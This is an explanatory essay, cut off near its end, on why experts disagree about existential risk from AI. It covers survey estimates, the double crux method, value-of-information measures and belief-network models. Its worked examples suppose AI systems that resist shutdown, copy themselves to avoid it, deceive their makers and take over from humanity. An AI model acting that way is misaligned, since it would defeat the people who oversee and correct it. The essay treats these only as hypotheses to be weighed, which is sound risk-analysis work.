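# Whether Disagreement About AI Risk Comes Down to a Few Cruxes or to Differences of Worldview

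## The dispute over AI risk and three ways it could be structured

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They usually worry that companies will build systems far more capable than people, that these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to correct them or switch them off. Other researchers, who work with the same technology and often know the same arguments, think the chance of this is close to zero. People in the field call the probability someone gives to such a catastrophe their "P(doom)". In this dispute, the pessimists are those with a high P(doom) and the optimists are those with a low one.

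### How far apart the estimates are

Expert estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with laboratory staff. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that extinction from AI within a decade is more than 10% likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on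 deep learning, told the BBC the same month that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Those are individuals whom journalists chose to quote. The best-known source on researchers in general is AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of the people contacted responded, and AI Impacts suspects that its sample underrepresents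 researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues from which it drew its names.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, from people who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a top record in predicting near-term events, put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The institute later brought together two groups that disagreed even more, with medians of 20% and 0.12%.

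Neither camp is uniform. Among the pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) declines to give a percentage but argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, speaks of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is more a warning about timing than a numerical estimate (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). LeCun is optimistic about avoiding an AI takeover, but not about AI as a whole. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names the capture and centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

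Most AI researchers do not hold views at either extreme. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

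### What the numbers measure

Some of this spread arises because people are answering different questions. Hubinger and Irving are talking about extinction. The AI Impacts question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expects people to survive for ever under the rule of machines should also give a high number. Portfolio warns readers not to treat the result as a probability of extinction, but people still do. On the TVW programme, Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, summarised the median view as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it", which leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition that the question does not contain.

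Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are scattered across the world and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every global institution would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. When the question is about catastrophe rather than extinction, estimates rise and the dispute nearly vanishes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% probability to catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. An optimist about extinction can accept those estimates, because "catastrophic" there means something like a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. Estimates also depend on the time frame. 80,000 Hours reports that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes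 from AI over a thousand years.

Another complaint is that the surveys plant the idea they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions, which he thought came from an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents saw four different wordings and gave similar answers to all of them, with a median of 5% on most and 10% on one. This only partly answers Dietterich, because all four wordings ask about extinction or something like it, and people who share his objection may not have taken part. Still, wording seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance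 to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the phrasing, which is a real effect but far too small to account for the gap between people like LeCun and Yampolskiy.

### Credence, odds and log-odds

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a proposition. Someone has a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe if a bet on it looks as good to them as a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red.

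A conditional probability is a credence on the supposition that something else is true. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported an expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical work. Someone who accepts both figures, and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, would have an overall credence of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% if they thought rapid progress 25% likely, and 8% if they thought it 75% likely.

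Two people who share these conditional probabilities can end up at most eight points apart, however much they disagree about the speed of progress. A wider gap requires disagreement about what would happen at a given speed. The forecasting tournament shows a similar pattern. According to 80,000 Hours, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause extinction, dividing each group's extinction estimate by 90% gives the chance of extinction given powerful AI, which is about 3.3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. Nearly all of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from what they think would happen after such AI arrives.

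Odds are the probability for a proposition divided by the probability against it, so a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. Suppose a person at 10% learns something three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength takes them to 9 to 9, or 50%. Equally strong evidence can therefore move a credence by different amounts, in this case 15 points and then 25.

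Taking the logarithm of the odds removes this distortion because it turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, a credence of 50% has log-odds of 0, a credence of 10% has −0.95, and each piece of evidence in the example adds 0.48. A piece of evidence adds its full 0.48 only if it is independent of the others. A person who adds 0.48 for each of two newspaper reports of the same experiment has counted one piece of evidence twice.

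On this log-odds scale, an optimist at 1% is as far from an optimist at 0.01% as from a pessimist at 50%, about two units in each case. The tournament's experts and superforecasters, at 3% and 0.38%, differ by less than three percentage points, but their log-odds are 0.91 apart, almost the distance between 10% and 50%. "Effectively zero" has no definite place on the scale. A credence of exactly zero would have log-odds of minus infinity, and no amount of evidence could shift it. Anyone who says "effectively zero" therefore presumably means some small number, and their position on the scale depends greatly on which one.

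### What the gap is, what would close it, and where it came from

The question of why people disagree about AI risk can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. The first is which propositions the two sides now give different credences to, and how much each difference contributes to the gap between their overall estimates of the risk. The second is what would close that gap, whether an experiment, an argument or ten more years of watching AI systems. The third is how people came to their beliefs, through their training, their colleagues and the books they happened to read.

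In Field's survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Field concludes that communication should start with such concepts. That is a proposal for reducing the disagreement, and the correlation behind it is evidence, at most, of how people came to their views. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are not worried have little reason to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme. Even if ignorance did produce the optimism, a different belief may sustain it now, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which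 35% of respondents accepted. Superforecasters in the tournament had heard the arguments at length, yet 80,000 Hours reports that the two sides barely converged.

A failed debate also does not show how the disagreement is structured. Two people might disagree only about whether a very capable AI would resist shutdown, and still argue for a decade because neither has such an AI to examine.

### Concentrated, diffuse and bundled disagreement

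The person at 10% and the person at 50% have odds that differ by a factor of nine. Their disagreement is concentrated if one or a few propositions account for most of that factor, so that settling them would close most of the gap. For example, two friends planning a drive to the coast might disagree only about whether snow has closed the mountain road, and a call to the highway office would end the argument. People who look for such a proposition call it a crux, which is roughly a claim that, if you changed your mind about it, would change your mind about the main question.

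The same factor of nine can come from ten separate considerations if the pessimist leans slightly further towards catastrophe on each, because ten factors of 1.25 multiply to about 9.3. This is diffuse disagreement, in which there are many small, largely independent differences and resolving any one of them would close little of the gap. For example, a woman might like a flat more than her partner does because she minds the street noise a little less, thinks the kitchen is a little bigger, and expects a somewhat shorter commute. If he proved her wrong about the noise, she would still like the flat more than he does.

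Bundled disagreement also involves many differences, but each supports the others and helps to interpret them. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether their brother will repay a loan. One thinks he is unlucky, so she puts his silence down to embarrassment and sees his new job as a fresh start. The other thinks he is unreliable, so she takes the silence as evasion and expects the job to last a month. When he pays back a tenth of the money, the first sister sees good faith and the second thinks he is buying time. If a bank statement then showed that he had gambled the rest away, the first sister might change her mind about the silence, the job and the repayment all at once.

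People use "worldview difference" both for several unrelated judgments that happen to point the same way and for a single outlook that produces them all. 80,000 Hours lists three ways in which the tournament's two groups see the world differently: sceptics expect change to be gradual, the groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate, and sceptics think the world is more resilient to catastrophe. These differences could be of either kind. Field uses "world views" more narrowly, for clusters of beliefs that correlate strongly with one another.

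If the disagreement is diffuse, a person's view on gradual change should be only weakly correlated with their view on regulation, and each question that researchers settle should narrow the disagreement by a small and fairly predictable amount. If it is bundled, people's answers to different questions should be strongly correlated, and settling one question may not narrow the disagreement at all, because each side interprets the result to fit its existing views. In rare cases, a settled question may lead people to abandon a whole set of views at once.

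Anyone trying to resolve the dispute has to assume one of these structures, even if only implicitly. If the disagreement is concentrated, it makes sense to find the decisive question and fund an experiment to answer it. If it is diffuse, no single experiment will resolve much, and evidence will have to accumulate slowly. If it is bundled, new results may keep failing to persuade people until the two sides work out why they interpreted earlier results differently.

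## What a crux is and how its weight is measured

EA Forum's *Crux* gives the example of someone who works on AI safety and would switch to another cause if they stopped believing that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. That belief is a crux for them. Many of the points people raise in arguments are not cruxes for anyone. A critic may object that operators could unplug a dangerous AI, hear a good answer, and stay just as unworried. The objection was not a crux for that critic, so debating it wasted both sides' time.

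### The double crux procedure

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) turned this idea into a method for two people who disagree about a statement, A. Duncan Sabien wrote it for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The two people look for a second statement, B, that meets three conditions listed in the CFAR copy of the essay. They must disagree about B as well as A. The person who believes A must be ready to drop it if they find that B is false. The person who rejects A must be ready to accept it if they find that B is true.

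Sabien's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person says yes, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other says no, and thinks this benefit is wishful thinking. If both positions really depend on whether uniforms have this effect, they have found a double crux. Their question about what schools should do has become one about how uniforms affect students, which somebody could study.

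Sabien counts finding B as success even before anyone knows whether B is true, because both people now accept that if B then A, and that if not B then not A. In the later handbook version, *Double Crux*, Sabien defines winning as both people coming to accept the same if-then statements.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The two people find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, as when one of them thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
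2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a test case. "Steve should be more sociable" is hard to argue about, and "Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday" is easier.
3. They look for double cruxes. Each can list their own cruxes alone and then compare lists, or they can search together, with each saying what would make them stop believing their claim.
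4. They test the candidate by imagining that B is true, and then that it is false, and noticing whether their view of A really changes.
5. They repeat the process with B in the place of A, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Step 4 matters most, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. A parent who favours uniforms might imagine a study showing that uniforms do nothing to reduce class distinctions, and notice that she still wants them because they end the morning argument over clothes. She has learned that B was not her crux.

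The method also requires people to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith in each other, be curious, and believe that the question has an answer. Sabien calls the search for cruxes the weakest part of the method as CFAR taught it, and according to the handbook, nobody had yet studied the technique formally.

Sabien also allows that people may find no single crux. One of them may have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the view. None of the eight is a crux under the strict definition, because the person could give up any three and still hold the view on the other five. Critics of double crux argue that most considered beliefs are closer to this case than to the school-uniform example.

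### Being a crux to some degree

The strict definition treats a view as something a person either holds or gives up. But the views in the AI risk dispute are credences, which can change by a little or a lot. Suppose the parent is 80% confident that uniforms are a good idea. Learning that she was wrong about class distinctions might lower her confidence to 75%, 30% or 5%. It makes sense to call class distinctions more of a crux for her the further her confidence would fall.

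To measure this, let U be the ultimate question, which here is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be a possible crux, such as whether an AI will resist being shut down by 2030. Four numbers then describe a person's view. Their credence in C is c. Their risk estimate supposing that C is true is a, and their risk estimate supposing that it is false is b. Their overall risk estimate, r, follows from the other three:

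r = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Sabien's perfect crux is the extreme case in which a is 100% and b is 0%, so r equals c. At the opposite extreme, a equals b, and the answer to C makes no difference. Most real questions fall in between.

The equation also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its two opposed groups, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out that an optimist who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will take them above 1%. If they did, their estimate would already be higher than 0.1%. So however open-minded optimists are, they cannot expect their estimate to rise by many percentage points.

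The numbers a and b are easy to misread as effects of C. If governments pass strict AI laws, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that something alarming has happened. A forecaster who gives a higher risk if the laws pass might therefore still think the laws are useful. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants answered this way, treating C as evidence about what sort of world they would be in. They also asked participants only for r, c and a, and worked out b from the equation, so any carelessness in those answers affects b as well.

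### Value of information

The report's first measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how far a person expects the answer to C to move their credence in U. It is based on the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. In base 10, someone who said 20% scores −0.70 if the event happens, and someone who said 28% scores −0.55.

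Now suppose that the right credence is p and a forecaster says q. The score that this costs them on average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability estimates are:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero if p and q are equal, and grows as they separate. The value of information of C is then:

VOI = c × KL(a, r) + (1 − c) × KL(b, r)

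If C is true, the person moves from r to a, and KL(a, r) is what they gain by reporting a instead of r. If C is false, they move to b and gain KL(b, r). The formula averages the two gains, weighting each by the probability the person gives to that outcome.

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and puts the risk at 28% if it does. The equation for r implies a risk of 15.7% if it does not. A positive answer is worth 0.0080 to her and a negative one 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

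That number means little on its own, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of the best possible question, which is U itself. Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20% would expect to gain 0.217 from learning for certain whether it will happen. Alice's question is worth 2.1% of that, which is fairly good for a pessimist by the report's standards.

Weighting by likelihood excludes some things that people would naturally call cruxes. An optimist might say that they would change their mind completely if an AI killed 100,000 people before 2030. But if they think this has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the question has almost no value of information for them, because they already expect the answer to be no. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags", and events that would make people much less worried "green flags". Double crux, as Sabien describes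 it, doesn't account for likelihood, so two people could follow it correctly and settle on a red flag that neither expects to see.

### Value of discrimination

VOI is about one person. A question can be informative for both sides of a dispute and still leave them as far apart as before, so the report has a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), for how far the answer to C should narrow the gap between two people. This requires a number for the size of their disagreement. If their risk estimates are p and q, the disagreement is:

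D(p, q) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

One of these terms is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's estimate, if the second person is right. The other is what the second would gain by adopting the first person's estimate, if the first is right. A little algebra gives a form that is easier to read:

D(p, q) = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

The disagreement is therefore the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. Using subscripts 1 and 2 for the two people, VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect once they know the answer to C:

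VOD = D(r₁, r₂) − [m × D(a₁, a₂) + (1 − m) × D(b₁, b₂)]

Here m is a compromise between the two people's credences in C, calculated by taking the square root of the product of their odds and converting it back to a probability. Rosenberg and colleagues call C a convergent crux if VOD is positive, meaning the two should expect to disagree less after learning the answer, and a divergent crux if VOD is negative, meaning they should expect to disagree more.

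The report illustrates this with another Alice and Bob, who disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether it does or not. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving. He puts the risk at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, which comes to 1% overall. Their disagreement now is 0.59 × 2.17, or 1.28. It falls to zero if AGI arrives, because both then put the risk at 60%, and rises to about 1.5 if AGI doesn't arrive. The compromise credence that AGI will arrive is 50%, since odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out, and the VOD is about 0.52.

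AGI is not a crux for Alice, because her a and b are the same and her value of information is zero. Any narrowing of the gap has to come from Bob, who is 99% sure that the answer will widen it. Expected disagreement rises from 1.28 to about 1.5 if we use his credence instead of the compromise, and falls nearly to zero if we use Alice's. The 0.52 is therefore what someone with the compromise credence would expect, and neither Alice nor Bob shares that expectation.

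### Splitting the gap between two people

VOD looks forward to what an answer would do. It is also possible to ask how much of the present gap in percentage points comes from different credences in C, and how much from different values of a and b. Writing c̄, ā and b̄ for the averages of the two people's numbers, simple arithmetic divides the gap, r₁ − r₂, into two parts:

credence part = (c₁ − c₂) × (ā − b̄)

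conditional part = c̄ × (a₁ − a₂) + (1 − c̄) × (b₁ − b₂)

The two parts always add up to the whole gap. The table gives three pairs of people, with the pessimist first in each.

| Pair | Person | c | a | b | Risk (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, pure crux | Pessimist | 90% | 50% | 2% | 45.2% |
| | Optimist | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Built from the figures of Rosenberg and colleagues | Pessimist | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
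| | Optimist | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |
| Invented, mixed | Pessimist | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| | Optimist | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |

In the first pair, the two people agree that the risk is 50% if C is true and 2% if it is false, and they differ only about how likely C is. The credence part is 0.8 × 48, or 38.4 points, which is the entire gap, and the conditional part is zero. Once they learn whether C is true, they will agree completely about the risk. Their disagreement is fully concentrated, which is the closest that people with credences can come to Sabien's double crux.

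The second pair takes its numbers from two separate examples in the report, where Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical participant's most informative question. Suppose both examples concerned the same question. It would be informative for both people, worth about 5% of the maximum possible VOI to the pessimist and nearly 10% to the optimist. But they agree that C has a 20% chance, so the credence part is zero and the question explains none of the gap between them. The conditional part, 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, accounts for the full 24 points.

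C would also move the two estimates in opposite directions, lowering the pessimist's from 25% to 6.2% and raising the optimist's from 1% to 3.37%. If C happens, the estimates end up less than three points apart. If it does not, which both think is four times as likely, the gap grows to a little over 29 points. The expected gap is therefore 24 points, the same as it is now.

Most real pairs would look more like the third, where the two people differ about everything. Their gap is 25.2 points, of which 7.8 come from the credence part and 17.4 from the conditional part. This split depends on averaging the two people's values of a and b. With the pessimist's own values in the formula, the credence part would be 12 points, and with the optimist's it would be 3.6. Averaging treats the two people alike, but it is a convention. It attributes 31% of the gap to the crux, while other reasonable conventions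 give anything from 14% to 48%.

If C is true, the third pair will be 30 points apart, and if it is false, 9 points apart. Their average credence in C is 40%, so the gap they should be expected to have after learning the answer is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 9 = 17.4 points, which is the conditional part. The credence part is how much of the gap the answer should be expected to close. Both readings hold as long as the pessimist would stay the more worried of the two either way. The credence part is, in effect, a VOD in percentage points, with the plain average of the credences as the compromise.

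It follows that a question on which two people have the same credence can never be expected to bring them closer together. The same holds on the report's logarithmic measure. Sabien's first condition, that the two must disagree about B as well as A, is therefore a mathematical requirement for expected convergence as well as sensible advice.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would close much of their gap, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That reasoning holds for people who agree on how likely C is. It fails for the first pair in the table, who are nearly 40 points apart but would agree completely once they knew whether C was true. In a similar example from the report, an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes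 explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but they give such growth chances of 1% and 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. Pairs like this could exist in the AI risk dispute, but evidence is needed to determine whether they are common.

### The choice of scale

All these results depend on how one measures a change in credence. Going from 0.1% to 0.3% is a change of 0.2 percentage points, but on the log-odds scale it is a change of 0.48, the same as going from 25% to 50%.

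The choice between percentage points and log-odds can decide whether a crux looks important. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 0.1%. They give a claim C a 10% chance of being true, and put the risk at 0.55% if it is true and 0.05% if it is false. A pessimist puts the risk at 25%, gives C a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 40% if C is true and 10% if it is false. If the optimist accepts the pessimist's credence in C and keeps everything else, their estimate triples to 0.3%. This closes less than 1% of the gap in percentage points, so C looks irrelevant, but it closes 19% of the gap in log-odds, which is a respectable share for one question. If instead the pessimist accepts the optimist's credence in C, their estimate drops from 25% to 13%, which closes 48% of the gap in percentage points but only 14% in log-odds. In percentage points, almost only the pessimist's changes of mind make a visible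 difference, while in log-odds both people's changes count more or less equally.

Whether a question is neutral or divisive can also depend on the scale. The pair built from the report's figures expects to be 24 percentage points apart after learning the answer, the same as now. On the logarithmic measure, the question has a VOD of about −0.11, and the pair should expect their disagreement to grow by 30%. The most likely answer is no, which lowers the optimist's estimate from 1% to 0.41%, a small change in percentage points but a large one in log-odds.

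Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their participants were at the low end of the range, where they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The first change is three times as large in log-odds, but the VOI formula does not use log-odds directly and gives the second change nearly nine times the weight of the first. The first change ranks higher only after each VOI is divided by the maximum possible for a person at that starting point, which is much smaller for someone near zero. The first change is then worth about 5% of the maximum and the second about 0.8%. Percentages of the maximum are therefore a better guide than raw values for comparing optimists with pessimists.

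Percentage points are a good scale for making decisions, because the expected number of deaths a policy prevents is proportional to how much it lowers the probability of the disaster. So cutting a risk from 25% to 13% does far more good than cutting one from 0.3% to 0.1%. Log-odds are usually better for working out why two people disagree, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale and an optimist's reasons show up as clearly as a pessimist's.

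However, log-odds work poorly at the extremes, because tiny risks that nobody can tell apart are far apart on that scale. One optimist in the institute's study put the risk at 0.0000001%, which is six units of log-odds below the optimists' median of 0.1%. That median is only two and a half units below a pessimist's estimate of 25%.

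## Mapping the dispute as a network of propositions

Value of information is measured one question at a time, but the questions in a real dispute depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI systems will have goals of their own will probably also doubt that they will deceive their makers, hoard resources or resist being switched off. These four apparent disagreements with a pessimist may be only one. The best argument that the disagreement over AI risk is concentrated is that most of the visible conflicts could be consequences of a few. A good enough diagram would show which. *Why They Disagree* (2025) looks for such root disagreements in transcripts of arguments about AI, and other researchers have tried to draw the diagram.

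### How a belief network works

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, consists of a diagram and a set of numbers. Each node in the diagram stands for a proposition, and an arrow from G to L means that a person's credence in L depends on whether G is true. For each node, the person supplies a credence for every combination of truth values of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows needs one number, a node with two needs four, and a node with ten needs 1,024.

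Missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. If G points to L and L points to U, with no direct arrow from G to U, then anyone who already knows the answer to L should learn nothing more about U from the answer to G. Leaving out arrows also reduces the number of credences needed. Giving a credence to every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no propositions takes more than a million numbers, but 80 are enough if no node has more than two incoming arrows.

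*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, names two advantages of these networks. The networks make explicit how propositions depend on one another, whereas simpler methods often treat them as unrelated. They also come with a rule for revising every estimate when new evidence arrives, such as a test result or an accident.

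### A three-node example

Let G be the proposition that advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, L that people will lose the ability to correct those systems or switch them off, and U that an existential catastrophe follows. G points to L, and L points to U. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that AI cannot cause a catastrophe unless people lose control. A person's overall risk estimate is then:

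r = [g × s + (1 − g) × t] × u

Here g is their credence in G, s is the chance that people lose control if G is true, t is the chance that they lose control if G is false, and u is the chance of catastrophe if people lose control. The table gives invented numbers for two people and shows how each person's risk estimate changes if they replace one of their numbers with the other person's.

| Number | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's risk after borrowing it | Optimist's risk after borrowing it |
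|---|---|---|---|---|
| g: AI systems pursue their own goals | 80% | 10% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| s: people lose control, if they do | 50% | 40% | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| t: people lose control, if they don't | 2% | 2% | 20.2% | 2.3% |
| u: catastrophe, if people lose control | 50% | 40% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Overall risk, with no borrowing | 20.2% | 2.3% | | |

Changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves is a form of sensitivity analysis. These two people disagree about three of the four numbers, but only their disagreement about G matters much. If the pessimist accepts the optimist's credence in G, their estimate falls from 20.2% to 3.4%, and no other swap takes it below 16%. That closes 83% of the gap on the log-odds scale, and giving the optimist the pessimist's credence in G closes 78%. A funder who could pay for only one experiment should therefore choose one about G.

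Evidence can also change credences against the direction of the arrows. If people did lose control of advanced AI, the optimist should raise their credence in G from 10% to 69%, even if nobody had looked inside an AI system to check. They had given loss of control a 5.8% chance, and 4 of those 5.8 points came from cases in which G is true.

### Cottier and Shah's map

The diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), which later projects started from, has no numbers in it. Cottier and Shah thought that people had explained the arguments for AI risk fairly well but had said too little about why anyone should favour one over another. They meant the diagram to show the hypotheses on which that choice depends.

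Fifteen of its boxes contain disputed questions. One is whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. Another is whether today's machine learning methods can reach human-level ability without fundamental changes. Other boxes contain scenarios, such as AI outcompeting people economically, or research strategies, such as working on the safety of current systems.

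The arrows between boxes are labelled, usually yes or no, and often include a short reason. For example, a reader who thinks goal-directed agents would have a worthwhile advantage over other designs follows an arrow to the conclusion that somebody will build them. Cottier and Shah call the arrows "soft relations" and warn that they are not logical implications. A few arrows are labelled "defer", for readers who think a question is too confused to answer yet.

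One question, whether the first AGI will be best understood as "a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent", has an unusually large influence. It is close to G in the example. Cottier and Shah describe it as a strong crux for the scenario of a superintelligence that nobody can correct. They think it also bears heavily on whether people would see a catastrophe coming and whether researchers need something close to a mathematical proof that a system is safe. If the disagreement is concentrated, one question should affect several others like this, though two people drew this map and chose what to include.

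The map openly leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This is sensible for a map of disputes among people who already worry about AI, but it is a problem for comparing pessimists with optimists, because an optimist may reject one of the omitted premises. A reader commented that the map also left out misuse of AI and the question of whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure.

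In the comments under the post, a reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted. One of the two mapmakers replied that, some months later, they could no longer be certain of the original reason. They also said they had left out another possible arrow because the connection was too weak to justify the clutter. Anyone drawing such a map has to make judgments like these, but readers can't tell from a missing arrow whether the link is weak or absent.

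### From a diagram to a model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to turn this diagram into a model that could be used for calculations. The team based its much larger map on a literature review and conversations with experts, and built it in software that accepts probabilities. The map starts with analogies and general expectations about AI, then covers the routes by which machines could reach high-level intelligence and how fast they might improve afterwards. It also covers "mesa-optimizers" (systems that come out of training with objectives of their own), the effects of safety research, and the ways people could lose control.

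An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node changes the probability of another, whether or not one causes the other. When the team first presented the map in 2021, it had not yet collected the experts' probabilities, and it expected people to dispute the connections as well as the nodes.

The project later quantified a smaller argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* models a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps. The first is that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan strategically, and the last is that such systems, having taken over, destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, gives the risk. Users can enter their own estimates or those of the researchers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked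 to review Carlsmith's report.

The article's case for this approach rests partly on a dispute about oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to decommission them. After analysts introduced a model that made everyone's assumptions explicit, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan, which California then made law. The example is encouraging, but those organisations had real platforms to inspect, and they needed to agree on a plan rather than on the probability of something that has never happened.

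Drawing networks by hand is slow, so *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to extract them from written arguments. The system turns a text into a hierarchy of claims and then attaches probabilities. As a check, two people separately extracted networks by hand from Carlsmith's report and another paper, and Meyer reports that they converged on the structure but varied in the probabilities. This mildly supports the idea that people can agree on the structure of an argument and disagree only about the probabilities. But both people were reading the same texts, and a critic of Carlsmith might have drawn an entirely different network.

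The network models of 2026 address narrower problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks because each node can hold a range of plausible values and the method does not need a history of disasters. Jackson and colleagues limit themselves to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI. They write that for catastrophic risks in general, people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A cyberattack is easier to map because specialists already recognise its stages.

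### Conditional trees

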